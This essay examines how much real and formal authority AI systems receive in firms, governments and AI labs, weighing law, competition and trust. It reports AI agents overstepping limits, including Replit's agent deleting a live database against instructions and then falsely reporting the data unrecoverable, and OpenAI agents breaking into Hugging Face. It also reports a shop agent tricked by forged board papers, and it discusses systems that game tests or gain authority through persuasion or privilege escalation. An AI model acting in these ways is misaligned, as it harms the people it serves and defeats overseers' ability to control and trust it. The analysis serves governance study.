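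Delegation was already rising before these products spread. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task had grown from 27% to 39%. Managers seem to keep management work for themselves, however. In the survey that accompanied the June report, they were 23% of some 9,700 respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many respondents doubted AI's ability, naming judgement and management as things it cannot yet do. The survey covered regular Claude users, so it missed people who avoid AI because they distrust it.

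### More work than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

Agents still depend on people, and about 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If a firm decides that it does, the obvious remedy is to let agents proceed without asking. Competition could then gradually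 increase the agents' authority without any manager concluding that they deserve it.

Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the agents and employs people who believe in them, but the same reasoning applies to any firm whose systems produce work faster than its staff can read it. Such a firm can sincerely tell VentureBeat that it still requires human approval. But each request that nobody reads increases its agents' real authority, even though their formal authority stays the same.

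A firm can also give its AI agents less authority than it announces. It may say that they can act alone, then impose spending limits, restrict their access and have staff interrupt them. A survey that covers only whether a human must approve agents' actions would rank this firm as more trusting than one that requires approval, even if its own agents control less of what happens.

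## AI in official posts, legal limits and authority withdrawn after failures

Governments can also announce more authority for an AI system than they give it. On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reports that he promised Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. The government did not explain who would oversee Diella.

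### Diella, a minister in name

Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped citizens find public services on the government's online portal. Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible", and according to Firstpost, the job of awarding them was to move from the ministries to the AI "step-by-step". On the ladder of roles, Diella would eventually have acted alone, and perhaps had the final say.

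Diella, Albania's AI "virtual minister", never legally joined the cabinet. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree left it out and made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person (a human being). Parliament's vote for the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 of a possible 140 votes while the opposition boycotted (Fortune, 2025), did not make Diella a minister.

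Diella's promised powers then shrank. In February 2026 it was still a chatbot, and an IT expert told Shehu (*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026) that there was no public evidence of it making decisions by itself. By August the plan was for Diella to help monitor purchases and evaluate bids at some later date. In September the economy minister said the target for bringing AI into public purchasing was autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

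On 17 November Rama presented a new purchasing system. Technology will support every step but people will make the decisions, according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that AI will analyse risk, and Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. Both assistants therefore seem to be on the lowest rung of the ladder, where they advise.

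Possible reasons for the retreat include the constitution, inadequate software and distrust, though the distrust concerns the people behind Diella more than the system itself. A bad award cannot be the reason, because Diella apparently never awarded a contract. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The investigation continues, and the suspect tenders do not include Diella's own development.

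Although software has no use for bribes, the officials who write its instructions may still accept them. Kayser-Bril argued in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, soon after the announcement, that an AI nobody can audit would make collusion safer, because someone could alter the code or the training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace. Albania's government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would address much of this concern if outsiders could do the auditing. As in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, trust in the system depended partly on trust in whoever controlled it.

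Candidates who promise to defer to AI have been rare and have won few votes. Kayser-Bril lists a British parliamentary candidate who promised to follow software and won 99 of 36,000 votes, and a mayoral candidate in Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised to let an AI govern and won 327 of 11,500. Unknown candidates usually do badly, so these results are weak evidence of distrust. Romania's government introduced an AI "councilor" in 2023 to summarise what citizens wanted. The prime minister's supposedly live conversation with it was staged, and its website stopped responding in early 2025.

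### Board seats, and a shop

Two state-linked investment groups have given AI systems a role at board meetings. International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, announced in February 2024 that a system called Aiden Insight would attend board meetings as an observer. It could analyse data and offer advice, but it had no vote. In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that its system, SKAI, would be a voting board member.

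A single vote changes the outcome only when the other directors are evenly split. If eight human directors each voted by tossing a coin, they would tie 27% of the time, and a ninth vote from an AI would break the tie. Real directors discuss a proposal first and usually agree, so SKAI's vote should decide far fewer cases. Its analysis could matter more than its vote if the human directors rely on it, and the same is true of Aiden Insight, so either system could have authority that its title doesn't show.

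For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude to run such a business.

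Anthropic kept the shop open, though. By December 2025 it had switched to newer models, opened branches in New York and London, and added a second AI system to act as chief executive. The shop's results improved, and Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI chief executive helped less and approved many of the concessions it was supposed to prevent.

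When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried a version of the shop in their newsroom, they used forged board papers to get it to give its stock away. Anyone who could imitate the shop's formal chain of command could control its prices.

| AI system | Title | What it could decide | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | "Minister" | Apparently nothing | The prime minister |
| Aiden Insight | Board observer | Nothing | The directors |
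| SKAI | Board member | One vote | The other directors, and the state as owner |
| Claude in Project Vend | Shopkeeper | Stock, prices and discounts | Anthropic and Andon Labs |

Of the four systems, the shopkeeper had the lowest title and the most authority. Anthropic could take this risk because the shop had about $1,000 to lose, which fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that principals give away the decisions that matter least to them. The sponsors of the systems with grander titles gave up little authority and gained publicity. Diella, for example, won an award for government innovation in Dubai in February 2026, according to Shehu.

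### Why a director has to be a person

The law prevents many companies from making an AI system a full director. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, the General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person but allows the others to be companies. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015, with room for exceptions, but ministers had not brought it into force ten years later.

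An AI system cannot itself become a director through the gap in the British rule, because software is neither a human being nor a company. But a company could become a director of the engineering firm, and that company's human directors could do whatever an AI system recommended. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that people could use a limited liability company in a similar way, by writing an operating agreement that binds the company to follow software's decisions. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. In both arrangements the AI would have real authority, but formal authority would stay with a legal person that somebody could sue.

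These rules cover seats on the board, but a board can delegate most of a company's work, and they don't stop the engineering firm from letting software place all its orders. The directors' duties are then the more important limit. British directors must use independent judgement and reasonable care, so a director who approved whatever an AI proposed would arguably break both duties, even if the proposals were good.

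In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. None of them had read the agreement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. A board that approved a sale on an AI system's summary alone would be in a similar position. However, Delaware has since let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so, which weakens the threat of personal liability.

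Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The provision refers to people and to the company's records, so a director who relied on an adviser who had used AI would probably be protected, but one who asked the AI directly might not be. Boards therefore have a reason to get AI advice through a human expert, even if the expert adds nothing to it.

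### What European law requires of the people in charge

European law also limits automated decisions made far below board level. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the case.

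In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. SCHUFA only supplied scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court based its ruling on the agency's real authority, even though the bank held formal authority.

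The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates human oversight. For uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, a system's design must let people oversee it effectively. An organisation that uses such a system must assign this task to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system, and they should know that people tend to rely on it too much. The law cannot make them pay attention, however. The paid testers could have stopped every dangerous command, but they stopped 13.6% of them.

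These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery. The Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify when automated decisions are lawful. Lawmakers have been easing or postponing some of the limits on AI's authority as the systems have become more able.

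Neither law restricts purchasing much. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company that loses an order to a rival cannot invoke Article 22, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include buying machine parts. Even if Albania were already in the EU, these two provisions would not clearly stop Diella from choosing between corporate bidders. The engineering firm's purchasing system is even less restricted, and its limits come mostly from the firm's own rules.

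### Who answers for the machine

Because nobody can sue or punish an AI system, somebody else has to answer for its decisions. A British court can ban a director from running companies for up to fifteen years, but has no equivalent penalty for software. The actor Anila Bisha had licensed her face and voice for the assistant on Albania's portal, and says nobody told her they would also be used for the AI minister. She sued the cabinet, the agency, a private company and Rama for €1 million.

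In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its website's chatbot had given him wrong information about fares. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. When Moffatt claimed the difference, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable, even though Air Canada had never given the chatbot formal authority to change its fares.

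Liability can keep a decision with people even when everybody trusts the system's ability and values. Suppose letting an AI system approve contracts would save a firm £200,000 a year, with a 1% chance of a mistake that costs £5 million. The expected loss is £50,000, so the firm should go ahead. But suppose the director who must approve the change would gain a £5,000 bonus and have a 1% chance of losing a position worth £1 million to her. Her expected loss is £10,000, so she refuses.

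Having a person to take the blame can also increase an AI system's authority. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. The head of purchasing who signs two hundred orders a day is in that position. As long as her signature protects her superiors, they have little reason to ask whether she reads the orders, so the AI system gains real authority.

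A new EU directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation from the makers of defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to private property, but not a business's own losses. If the engineering firm's purchasing system orders the wrong machine, the firm will have to rely on its contract with the vendor. A vendor that agreed to cover such losses would give the firm a good reason to delegate more, and would show how much it trusts its own product.

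### Permissions withdrawn after failures

Some organisations have cut an AI system's permissions after something went wrong. Such cases can show that AI authority is sometimes limited in practice, but not how often. Failures tend to be reported, but a firm that quietly widens its system's access, or restores it a month later, has no reason to announce it.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose product lets people make software by describing it. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then wrongly reported that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The agent kept its authority to write and run code, but the company began to separate the database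 an agent works on from the one a live business uses, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

Amazon's case is less clear. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an outage at the company's cloud business the previous December had followed a decision by its own coding agent, Kiro, to delete and rebuild part of a system. The outage lasted thirteen hours and affected one service in one region. Amazon blamed human error because the engineer involved had wider permissions than he should have, and it said any tool could have caused the same problem. But it also began to require a second person to review access to live systems. If Amazon is right, the failure had more to do with the agent's access than with its judgement, and the new review requirement is consistent with that explanation.

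Both companies kept using their agents but imposed something like the ceiling in the stock example, as the economic models predict when a principal learns that an agent is less reliable than she thought. Only Replit's case provides much evidence about trust as distinct from ability, because Lemkin's agent broke an explicit instruction. A firm that learns its agent may ignore rules has reason to rely on technical barriers instead.

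OpenAI has withdrawn permissions from models it had not yet released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, after a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. It then resumed, but according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

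### Limits that AI companies put on their own models

The same document describes a limit that applies before any failure. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A new model therefore starts with little authority inside the company and gains more as the evidence accumulates.

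Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more able. An able model is worth most to Anthropic in this research, and a model with the wrong aims could do lasting harm there because it would help to build its successors.

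These limits count against the claim that ability and competition settle how much authority AI systems get. The two companies know best what their models can do and compete directly with each other, yet both have held back a model's authority for reasons other than lack of ability. The sacrifice has been modest so far. If Anthropic had a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about a ninth of the time that each one was its newest. Both companies also wrote their own rules, so the managers who would gain most from relaxing them have the power to do so.

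## What follows for more advanced AI

A 14-day wait does Anthropic little harm, but a company that risked losing its lead might not keep such a limit. Writers on advanced AI disagree about what will happen as such limits become a greater disadvantage. Some expect institutions to keep controlling how fast AI systems gain authority. Others expect competition to make firms delegate whether or not they trust the systems. AI systems might also gain authority that nobody meant to give them. There is also a case for deliberately handing over most important decisions once the systems' values are good enough.

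### Institutions that hold the pace

Like Patel, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think intelligence is not the main issue. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the main issue is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI systems may keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but argue that people would lose control only if that capability turned into power. They want to keep capable systems from becoming powerful, whereas most alignment work tries to make powerful systems safe.

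They are optimistic because of how organisations adopt technology. A system has to prove reliable on minor decisions long before it is allowed to make important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. So a system with the wrong values should fail early, while its mistakes still do little harm. This works only if the fault also shows up in minor decisions.

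Adoption also takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. The engineering firm would have to rewrite its approval rules and supplier contracts before a purchasing system could do much by itself. Where errors are dangerous, testing slows adoption further. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected the doctors' own judgement.

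Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to punish firms that control their AI badly. They cite self-driving car companies: Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A handful of companies is thin evidence, and Waymo may have had better technology. They also give social media as a counterexample. TikTok put pressure on its competitors to fill their feeds with more recommendations, and critics blame the recommendation algorithms for many social ills. Research on those harms is inconclusive, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that markets did not keep the companies' interests in line with society's and that regulators were slow to act, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to a feed than to a car. Some bad decisions in an office are also harder to detect than others. A firm soon notices that it has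 bought the wrong part, but it may never notice that its software has been choosing slightly worse job candidates.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expected human and organisational change to set the pace. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that this would also apply to an AI system that improved itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it. For example, a purchasing system that rewrote its own code would still need the finance director's signature.

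The argument assumes that these limits will last even as removing them becomes more profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI's competitive benefits might be large enough to break the usual pattern, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

### What competition does to the threshold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose to competitors that give AI systems substantial control. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because each manager has an ordinary commercial reason to hand over a little more control as the systems get better and faster at choosing investments and managing supplies.

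Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a firm can't have a person approve every action, because the person either stops paying attention or makes the firm too slow to compete. They propose controls that take less of people's time, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access its task requires. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI work once it becomes fast, large and complex enough.

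Patel's expectation that automated firms will outcompete everyone else fits this second position. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he argues that the biggest advantages of AI workers come from a firm's ability to copy them, merge them and run as many as it needs, rather than from how clever each one is. He is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Patel also claims that power depends on trust, but if he is right about automated firms, that dependence limits AI much less than it seems to. Even if most managers went on distrusting AI systems, the systems would still gain authority as firms that delegated to them replaced firms that did not.

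The stock example can show how this pressure works. The finance director delegated only if the square of the manager's bias, b², was below q/12, where q is the chance that she knows the right amount. Now let c be the cost of not delegating, such as the orders that the firm loses while its rivals' software answers customers within seconds. Delegation then pays if:

b² < q/12 + c

If the agent always knows the right amount (q = 1), a cost of 0.05 raises the most bias the director will tolerate from 0.289 to 0.365. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what competition costs any real firm.

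In this example, it takes a lot of competitive pressure to make the director tolerate much more bias. When c is 0.05, which is 60% of what he loses on average by deciding alone, he tolerates only about a quarter more bias. For him to tolerate twice as much, c would have to reach 0.25. Competition also lowers the ability an agent needs to be given the decision. Without competition, an agent who knows nothing about demand never gets it. With c at 0.05, even that agent gets it if its bias is below 0.224, because the director loses less from the agent's quick guess than from his own slow one.

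A ceiling on orders remains worthwhile. At a bias of 0.365, the director's average loss with a fully informed agent is 0.133 if the agent can order anything, and 0.068 under the best ceiling. An agent can obey a ceiling without waiting for anyone, so the firm can keep this limit and still match its rivals' speed. Competition most threatens limits that cause delay, such as sending every large order to a person.

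How much a firm loses by not delegating decisions to AI also depends on the law. If the law required every firm in a market to keep a person in charge of some decision, none would fall behind its competitors by obeying. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines once competed by skimping on safety, until regulation made companies bear the costs. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that firms enriched by AI will use their money to influence the regulators. The EU's postponement of its oversight rules is consistent with that worry but does not show who caused the delay.

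Kulveit and colleagues describe a problem that well-behaved AI systems would not remove. Companies now serve people largely because people have money to spend, and most people earn it by working. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, each system could do exactly what its firm wanted while the economy as a whole met people's needs less and less. A system's institutional alignment would not help if the organisation itself had moved away from serving people.

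*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The scenarios also assume that delegating to a misaligned system harms a firm less than falling behind would. So far, firms feel pressure in both directions. Most respondents to the Vanson Bourne survey wanted both faster authorisation of AI projects and more effective control over them.

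### Authority that nobody granted

Both positions assume that somebody gives AI systems their authority, whether freely or under pressure. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on the discussion site GreaterWrong, borrows the novelist Patrick Rothfuss's distinction between inherent power, which is part of the person who has it, and granted power, which comes from other people. A billionaire's power is mostly granted, because banks and companies respond to her passwords and signature. The essay compares granted power to holding the key to a lock. Intelligence can help someone open the lock without the key, as a hacker does. "Privilege escalation" is the computing term for gaining more access than a system's owner allowed.

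Limits on delegation restrict only the power a principal grants. An agent that can steal a password, or persuade someone to use one for it, can gain access regardless of how much bias the principal would have tolerated. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without permission. However, breaking into another company's computers still gives an agent far less power than running the company would.

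Persuasion is a less dramatic route and probably more common in an office. Park notes that an AI system that chooses the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign everything. Suppose the purchasing system looks at forty suppliers and shows the head of purchasing three. She chooses freely among them, but the system has already made most of the decision. Park also cites Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), who found that advocates supply selective information and that competition between them helps correct for this. The firm could therefore ask another vendor's system to argue for the suppliers that the first system left out.

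Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They give little weight to tests in which the listener loses almost nothing by being wrong. Even if their prediction is right, it offers organisations little protection, because a manager who lets an AI system decide gives away her employer's authority and may not be acting against her own interests, since it may save her work.

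*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a conflict between organisations and their workers over when to delegate to AI. The organisation wants a worker to delegate only when the organisation expects to gain. The worker also counts the effort she saves, so she sometimes delegates when the organisation expects to lose. For example, if she would pay £30 to avoid checking a supplier's accounts, she will leave the job to the AI even when its mistakes cost the firm £20 on average. For her, not delegating has a £30 cost even if there are no competitors.

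*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* suggests that a sufficiently superior AI could gain great power through intelligence alone, though there are reasons for doubt. The essay points out that no individual seems to have done this since people began to organise the world around power granted by others. It may also get harder as people protect more of the world with better security.

History may be a poor guide here if thousands of AI copies can act as a collective, as the reader who replied to Patel argued. This is a good answer to the claim that power depends on getting many people to collaborate, but it explains less well how the copies would obtain money, computers or the right to sign a contract, all of which people currently control. The copies also might not cooperate. If one copy of a model is buying for the engineering firm and another is selling for its supplier, they have opposite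 instructions. The danger is greatest if they share a goal that overrides those instructions.

### Handing over on purpose

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually choose to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. The blogger says these systems could be more virtuous than people, decide better, and keep up when events move very fast, and adds that a human veto would not help, just as a beginner's veto would not improve Magnus Carlsen's chess.

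The essay sets six conditions for the transfer:

- strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims
- real skill at moral philosophy
- willingness to revise their values
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question
- a record of good low-stakes decisions, "say, the running of a company"

Most of these conditions concern values or character, so the position that would give AI systems the most authority also requires the most trust. It also treats control of a whole company as a trial run, though almost no real firm has gone that far. But it gives an ordinary firm little reason to hand over control. Bentham's Bulldog worries about AI systems that only maximise profit, and adds that the argument does not count against limiting their power in private firms.

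The chess comparison depends on everyone agreeing what winning means. When people disagree about aims, there is no score to show that the AI decided better. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems reason better than the best humans. That would test the systems' reasoning, but philosophers disagree about the conclusions.

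Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a further objection from the philosopher David Estlund. Estlund calls the idea that knowing best gives someone the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Bentham's Bulldog answers that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, and that voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can remove representatives, so the essay suggests that any early transfer of power should be reversible through a legal process.

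To stop one company or government from using such a transfer to seize power, governments could require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. This would help against a bias that one company had built into its model, but less against errors the models share, for example because they were trained on much the same text.

### Whether trust grows with ability

If trust grew with ability, a firm would not have to choose between them. An abler system makes fewer mistakes, and a model that works for thousands of firms builds up a record much faster than any employee could. Dixon observes that older theories of decision rights mostly settle in advance who decides. With an AI system, an organisation can adjust authority as the system's record develops. AI can also help people check other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress in AI improves both deception and its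 detection, and that people have the advantage of being able to examine a system's internals.

Insurance could extend this trust to firms that cannot judge a system themselves. An insurer that covers a system's mistakes risks its own money, so it has reason to be careful, and a low premium is a sign that it thinks the system is safe. But widely used systems may be hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a £5 million loss. If their losses are independent, the insurer pays for about ten a year, or £50 million, and rarely for more than twenty. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and £5 billion in one year out of a hundred.

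Testing builds less trust if a system can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 5% chance that a system cuts corners in 2% of cases, and a 95% chance that it never does. After 200 clean trials, the chance that the system is one that cuts corners falls to about 0.1%. But if such a system would recognise 95% of the trials as tests and behave perfectly in them, the same record lowers the chance only to about 4%, and the firm would need about 4,000 clean trials to reach 0.1%. More capable systems are probably better at recognising tests, so a clean record may become weaker evidence as systems improve.

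An AI system that behaves well until it has power would pass every early stage. This is the main difficulty for the idea that small decisions will expose bad values before large ones are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on before and during use.

When an AI system's work is too hard to check, staff may also hesitate to question it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in skill or rank can keep junior crew from speaking up about a mistake. A purchasing clerk who thinks an order looks wrong may likewise assume that the system knows something she does not. She would then be least likely to object to the systems with the best reputations.

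Rost argues that when the gap becomes very large, several safeguards fail together. A legislature can safely give power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its record and take the power back, all of which require some understanding of what the bank is doing. Rost is writing about a superintelligent system with a role in government, which is very different from an AI system in a purchasing office. People trust surgeons whose work they cannot judge, but they rely on other surgeons to judge it. If only AI systems could judge an AI system's work, people would need a reason to trust the systems doing the judging.

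Trust can also fall because people use a system for tasks it does badly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes how this might happen. Managers see good test scores and tell staff to use the system. Under pressure, staff give it unsuitable work, errors follow, and people lose trust and restrict it to a few tasks that seem safe. A more capable system could then end up with less authority than a weaker one introduced slowly.

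### Quick results and contested aims

A firm usually learns within weeks whether it ordered the right part. Other decisions can take years to judge even when everyone agrees on the goal, such as making a profit from a new product. If the firm closes a plant, it may never learn whether it chose the right one, because the owners, the workers and the town disagree about what "right" means.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Better models may close that gap, because a task can be open-ended without its aims being contested. Researchers can largely agree on what makes a paper good, even though no automatic test can score it. But a better model would not resolve a disagreement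 over aims, such as the one between the workers and the owners about the plant.

The four positions make different predictions about these two kinds of decision.

| Position | Results are quick to verify | Aims are contested |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions hold the pace | AI gains authority step by step, as its record grows and firms reorganise | People keep the decision and use AI for advice |
| Competition erodes the demand for trust | Firms delegate early, because slower ones lose business | People still sign, but AI supplies the facts, options and drafts |
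| AI gains authority nobody granted | Access given for routine work becomes a way to get more | Persuasion is most effective, because nobody can prove the advice wrong |
| Handing over is desirable | AI proves itself here first | These are the decisions most worth handing over |

The first two positions both predict that software will take over much of the purchasing office, and disagree mainly about how soon. Contested decisions would distinguish them better. If boards regularly rejected or rewrote AI proposals about closures and pay, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If boards approved nearly all of them unchanged, that would fit Kulveit and colleagues better, although they might also do so because the proposals were good.

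Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money the systems spend without supervision. Researchers would have to measure who has real authority, since people could keep formal authority whichever position is right.

The fourth position would give AI systems the decisions for which their track records are least informative. A system that has placed 3,000 orders without a mistake has shown that it can buy parts, but not how it would weigh a town's jobs against a dividend. Bentham's Bulldog would address this with a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. People would then see the system's reasons and could compare its advice with what later happened. They would still disagree about some of the outcomes, and the longer they relied on the advice, the more real authority the system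 would already have.
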